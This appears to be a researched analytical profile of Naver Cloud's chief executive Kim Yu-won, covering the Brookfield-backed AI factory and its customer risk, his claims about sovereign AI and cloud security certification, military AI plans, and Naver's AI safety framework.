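The number of chips is also uncertain. *네이버, 브룩필드·엔비디아서 14조 투자 유치…200㎿ AI 팩토리 구축* (변, 2026) equated 200 MW with about 100,000 GPUs, or 2 kilowatts each. Naver Cloud's own figures for a Vera Rubin room imply only 50,000 to 61,000 GPUs. Part of the gap may be because the plan also includes Blackwell GPUs, which need less power.

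### Customers and doubts about demand

Naver announced its first customer on 12 November 2026. An American company that runs AI models for others agreed to buy about 2 trillion won of computing, equivalent to 20 MW, according to 정 (2026) in *네이버 "2조원 규모 AI 인프라 계약⋯물류 자회사 설립, 배송 경쟁력 강화"*. Choi said this completed the search for customers for the initial 2027 volume. The contract covers little more than a third of the 55 MW due in the first half of that year, so either the initial volume is smaller than 55 MW or Naver will use much of that capacity itself. Naver was in talks with more than ten other companies.

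A signed contract is much better evidence of demand than the earlier announcements, but this one may not leave much profit. By Huang's benchmark, building 20 MW costs $1.2 billion, or about 1.6 trillion won, which leaves around 400 billion won of the contract for electricity, staff, interest and profit. The estimate is rough because the benchmark is general and the buildings will outlast the contract, but Naver clearly needs more customers after this one.

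The main worry is Naver's guarantee, which amounts to 18 trillion won, as 유 (2026) reported in *18조원 지급보증 안은 네이버···AI 팩토리 고객 확보가 성패 가른다*. The plan's success therefore depends on winning outside customers. Naver made an operating profit of 451.3 billion won in the third quarter of 2026, so the guarantee equals about ten years of profit at that rate. The first customer has committed for only four or five years, depending on the chip, which is shorter than Naver's guarantee to Brookfield, according to 전 (2026) in *최수연이 내세운 '2조 AI 수주'...브룩필드는 첫 고객 계약보다 긴 네이버 보증을 받았다*. If that customer leaves and nobody replaces it, Naver must still ensure that Brookfield gets its fees.

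In August, before Naver signed either contract, its finance chief, Kim Hee-cheol, answered questions about demand by arguing that Naver, unlike other cloud companies, needs large numbers of AI chips itself and can balance customers' demand with its own (박, 2026, *김희철 네이버 CFO "AI 팩토리 수급 안정성 문제 없어"*). He added that having Nvidia as a shareholder would help with chip supply, and that having customers on contracts of different lengths would reduce the financial risk.

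The first part of this answer depends on how much computing Naver can use. The 4,224 B200s would take up less than a tenth of 200 MW, even if they drew as much power as Vera Rubin chips. If Kim was right in 2025 that 60,000 GPUs would not meet Naver's own needs, the group could fill most of the new capacity without outside customers. But Naver would then have to pay Brookfield from its earnings in search, shopping and other services, which would be a different business from the one Kim described in Taiwan.

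## Kim's public statements on sovereign AI, security and risk

Kim began talking about sovereignty within two months of becoming sole chief executive, and has used the word more broadly as Naver Cloud's business has expanded. Kim made all of these statements as the head of a company that sells what Kim recommends, so they are evidence of Kim's public position but not of Kim's private beliefs.

### From local data centres to national security

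In February 2023, Kim discussed sovereignty mainly as a matter of obeying other countries' laws. At Naver's developer conference, Kim said the company needed "sovereign cloud", a cloud service that follows a country's regulations and runs from a data centre there, in order to sell abroad, according to NAVER's *A World Where AI Becomes Everyone's Competitive Edge* (2023). The page is dated to the speech but mentions the release of HyperCLOVA X that August and the opening of GAK Sejong that November. Someone must have revised it later, so the definition may not be in Kim's original words.

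By June 2023 Kim was applying the idea to AI and to South Korea. Naver Cloud and LG AI Research had become co-chairs of an industry council of 105 companies. According to NAVER, Kim promised to combine HyperCLOVA X with other members' technology "to maintain sovereignty in the global AI competition", but did not define "sovereignty".

Kim gave a fuller account of sovereign AI in March 2025, at Nvidia's conference in San Jose. According to NAVER's summary of the speech, he described it as AI that understands the language and culture of a particular country or company, and said that building and running it requires a chain of technology, from the model to the supercomputers, data centres and cloud. He considered sovereign AI even more important where security was tight, and gave the Bank of Korea and Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power as examples. Naver Cloud had built the nuclear company's system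 on more than 40 years of internal data.

A month later, at a press event in Seoul, Kim cited the war between Russia and Ukraine and called sovereign AI "a necessity directly tied to national security", according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Naver claims its open source HyperClova AI models can rival ChatGPT 4o* (2025). Kim also said that South Korea was almost the only country besides the United States and China with the capabilities to build it. France is at least one other, as the home of Mistral, with which Naver Cloud now works. In a press release the same day, Naver quoted Kim as saying that no single company could achieve sovereign AI and that it required the capabilities of the whole nation.

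Kim criticized a competitor, the telecoms company KT, for its announced plan to develop sovereign AI with Microsoft. "Simply importing foreign technology and rebranding it as sovereign is absurd," Kim said, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Won Kim, Naver Cloud CEO*, adding that a nation was not sovereign if an American president's order could decide its fate.

The objection about where the technology comes from also applies to Naver Cloud, which trains its models on American chips and offers HyperCLOVA X to countries for which it would be a foreign import. The objection about control is stronger, because a foreign government might order a supplier to cut off a service, while a model on the customer's own machines would keep running. But an American president can also restrict sales of Nvidia's chips, so Naver Cloud's own position is less secure than Kim's remark implied.

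In November 2025 Kim introduced "Sovereign 2.0", saying it extended the earlier focus on language and culture to industry and daily life to make the country more competitive. NAVER Cloud (2025) gives Kim's keynote definition as an AI ecosystem that reflects a country's own language, culture and values and uses its own data and infrastructure. Kim called partnerships with carmakers, shipbuilders and defence companies crucial. One of the company's examples was an assistant for farmers, developed with the machinery maker Daedong, that turns spoken conversation into farming records and understands regional dialects. Kim's account of "Sovereign 2.0" described the markets Naver Cloud wanted to enter more than it clarified what sovereignty means.

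Kim's definition did not require the model or the chips to be domestic. In October 2026, Bae Seong-jun explicitly said the same of his own definition, which rests on control over decisions. These decisions included where a country keeps its data, which security rules apply, and who may change a service's price or functions. In 최's report of the talk, Bae treated the cloud as the crucial layer of AI infrastructure, because a country can buy chips and put up buildings fairly quickly but needs years of experience to run shared systems safely for many customers.

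Bae's definition is clearer than any of Kim's, and it fits Kim's objection to presidential orders. It is harder to reconcile with Kim's scorn for imported technology, because KT's project with Microsoft could count as sovereign if KT kept enough control over it. Bae spoke nine months after the government had removed Naver Cloud's model from a competition because of a Chinese component, when the company was working more closely with Nvidia. By then, a definition based on control suited the company better. Kim does not appear to have withdrawn the remark about KT.

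### The dispute over cloud security rules

At the same April 2025 event, Kim defended the Cloud Security Assurance Program (CSAP), the certificate that a cloud company needs to serve South Korean public bodies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services wanted its middle level. They were also asking the government to relax its standards on physical network separation, which means keeping systems on separate equipment instead of dividing shared equipment with software. Kim's argument had three premises:

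1. The requirements are safeguards for critical infrastructure.
2. Foreign companies that want this business should meet South Korea's standards. Asking the country to lower them is "crossing the line".
3. The private market is fully open, and South Korean companies widely use foreign clouds.

Kim concluded that the rules were neither trade barriers nor protectionism, and that the United States was overstepping by demanding their removal.

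The premise about infrastructure is sound for a power grid or a tax system. But the certificate has levels, so the government evidently considers some public systems less sensitive than others. Kim would need to show that physical separation is necessary at the middle level in particular, and does not do so in the reported remarks.

A country's right to set its own standards doesn't answer the American complaint that the rules work as a trade barrier, because a rule can do that even if it applies to everyone. A global cloud company keeps its costs down by running the same systems for customers in many countries, and physical separation forces it to set aside equipment for one government. If software separation and encryption protected the data equally well, the rule would burden foreign competitors without making anyone safer. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether physical separation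 stops attacks that the alternatives would let through. Kim did not address this question in the reported remarks.

Foreign companies had 62.1% of South Korea's market for rented computing infrastructure in 2021, according to figures Bae presented in October 2026. This is good evidence that the private market is open, but it is little help in judging the public market, which is the one in dispute. Bae also weakened Kim's denial of protectionism by arguing that the public sector is practically the only stable source of demand from which domestic companies can gain operating experience, since private customers tend to prefer global providers. Bae was asking the government to buy more cloud services, not to exclude foreign companies, but this was still an argument from industrial policy, whereas Kim had defended the rules purely on security grounds.

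Naver Cloud sells to public bodies and gains if the largest American companies can't sell to them. Kim may still be right, but this is a good reason to want evidence from someone with less at stake. The market is also smaller than official plans suggest. According to Bae's figures, 42.4% of public information systems are in the cloud, against a government target of 100% by 2030. The interior ministry's budget for moving systems to the cloud fell from 178.6 billion won in 2022 to 65.2 billion in 2026.

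The security certification rules may soon change. Bae referred to an overhaul of the system and asked that it not disadvantage domestic companies because of what they had already invested, which suggests Bae expected easier terms for newcomers. But Bae did not name CSAP, and it is unclear what a new system would require or when it would start.

### Returns on AI and the use of benchmarks

Kim has been more cautious about the economics of AI than about its strategic importance. Discussing the supposed AI bubble at the November 2025 press conference, Kim said that overheated investment had been a concern for some time and that AI creates value only if its results exceed its costs. 비즈한국 reported that Kim also called AI an unstoppable historical trend and argued for bold investment in GPUs and infrastructure.

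The two positions are compatible if the investment pays off, but Kim didn't say how to measure the results or how long to wait for them. 비즈한국 understood Kim to mean social as well as economic benefit, which is an easier standard to meet. A service that calls lonely elderly people can be worth having even if it earns little. Financial returns are the relevant measure for the AI factories, which Naver has since backed with an 18-trillion-won guarantee.

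In May 2026 Kim told Lee and other reporters that competition in AI was shifting from models to infrastructure, and that comparing models by benchmark scores alone was "not always the best approach". Kim wanted to find the best balance of performance and cost and make models that solve customers' real problems. These are reasonable priorities for a buyer too, because a company that wants to search its own technical manuals learns more from trying a model on them than from its score on a mathematics test, and a slightly weaker model may be much cheaper to run.

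Kim's preference for customer results over benchmarks is also convenient for a company whose models are not at the top of the rankings. In 2025, Naver Cloud published the nine benchmarks on which its small model did well. Its technical head, Sung Nak-ho, said that year that the company had complained when Stanford University's AI Index left out HyperCLOVA X. Public tests are still useful because they let outsiders check a seller's claims, while customer results usually stay private.

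### AI as a means of attack

Kim spoke at Cyber Summit Korea, which South Korea's National Intelligence Service helped organise, on 17 September 2026, two weeks after Naver Cloud's consortium won the contract for the cybersecurity model. He said that Naver Cloud had more than 100 security staff, spent over 40 billion won (about $30 million) a year on security and would spend more. The GPUs it had committed to the cybersecurity project were worth about five times that annual budget.

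Kim described AI as a new means of attack and said that both attackers and defenders could now use it to analyse and respond quickly. Hackers were publishing new AI methods, learning from one another and holding AI-based contests, one of which Naver Cloud had entered as part of a multinational team. Kim concluded that security depends on continually building skills and not on defence alone.

Kim also called for international cooperation, because these risks cross borders. According to 방, Kim's examples were a NATO exercise (apparently Locked Shields, in which teams defend computer networks against a simulated attack), the United Nations' "global mechanism" and the hacker convention DEF CON. Countries can practise together and share what they learn about attacks while still running their own sovereign AI models. Kim also described the security model as infrastructure for national competitiveness,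 and wanted small and medium-sized companies involved so that results tested in the field would feed into policy and then into products.

### Military AI

Kim has a more direct role in defence than in most of Naver Cloud's other business. On 31 May 2026 the company announced a military AI task force that would start work the next day, and a representative said Kim would lead it personally, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Cloud Establishes Dedicated Military AI Organization Led by CEO Yuwon Kim*. The task force covers models, business development and publicity.

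At a seminar for military officials on 18 September, Kim gave only the welcome, and other executives explained the company's plan. Kim said that Naver Cloud's AI and software should help strengthen the country's defence, and hoped that what the company built would spread around the world. Yu Kyung-beom, who runs the defence business, proposed that Naver Cloud first train a "half-finished" model on public and unclassified military data. Engineers would then take the model and its tools into the military's closed network and complete it there with classified data, according to iNews24. The armed forces would keep control of the data and the model, and would start with tasks whose results they could measure, such as logistics, training and administration.

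At an international army conference on modelling and simulation in Daejeon on 3 November 2026, Kim argued that the armed forces should keep control while quickly adopting proven civilian technology, Edaily reported. According to the article's headline, Kim called for fast field trials and subscription-based infrastructure.

The case for speed is fairly strong. Yu estimated that adopting a weapon takes about ten years (정, 2026, *유경범 네이버클라우드 총괄 "AI가 바꾼 전장⋯민군 융합으로 함께 진화"*), while AI models change within months. A model chosen at the start would be long out of date by the end. With a subscription, the supplier can keep improving the model, but Naver Cloud also gets a steady income and the armed forces depend on it for updates. The armed forces would have real control only if they could keep running the system, and bring in someone else to maintain it, after the contract ended.

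Control over a supplier is also different from human control over a weapon. At the September seminar, another executive, Lee So-eun, said AI would present options with their likely effects and risks, and the commander would always make the decision. According to Kim, Naver Cloud's design also requires the military to test and approve new models before deploying them. These are good safeguards for a command post, where an officer has time to compare options.

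It is less clear that they are enough for drones. At the same seminar, Sung showed a simulation in which AI controlled a drone's route and manoeuvres, and said the company was already testing on real aircraft. Naver Cloud also wants approved models to keep working when communications fail. A commander can't approve each move of a drone that is out of contact, so someone has to decide beforehand what it may do alone. Kim reportedly argued in Daejeon that the military should keep control, but that does not settle what a drone may do when it is out of contact.

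An OECD incident monitor has listed Naver Cloud's small military model as a potential risk. The entry, *Naver Cloud Unveils Lightweight AI Model for Military Applications in South Korea* (2026), notes that the model has caused no harm so far. The entry is weak evidence of danger because an AI system wrote the summary and the OECD does not present it as an official view.

### AI safety and the AI Basic Act

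English-language coverage has no public statement by Kim about alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), humans losing control of AI, or South Korea's AI Basic Act, though Kim may have discussed these subjects in Korean. The closest known remark is from the September security speech, in which Kim said that defending with AI meant protecting the safety of the AI itself. In that setting, Kim probably meant protecting it from attackers.

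The Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Choi, Ko and colleagues describe it as the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the European Union's. Ha Jung-woo, then head of Naver Cloud's AI Innovation Center, called for a basic law at a seminar in July 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jung-woo*. Ha worked at Kim's company, but Kim may not have shared his view.

Naver's first AI safety framework, from June 2024, dealt with misuse and with "loss of control", meaning that humans can no longer influence an AI system, according to Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI*. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0*, published in July 2026, no longer uses the phrase "loss of control". It concentrates on services and on three kinds of harm: to life and physical safety, to economic value, and through unjust discrimination.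 It requires services with a high impact in sensitive fields to be assessed before launch and checked again afterwards.

The policy does not name Kim. It makes the teams that develop models and run services responsible for carrying it out, so Kim's staff presumably do much of the work. These teams receive guidance from an AI Safety Center, which Naver set up in March 2026 under its chief corporate responsibility officer. The board of directors has the final say. One stated aim of the policy is to prevent AI from threatening anyone's life or physical safety. The policy does not mention military uses, and it is unclear whether the center reviews the work of Kim's defence task force.
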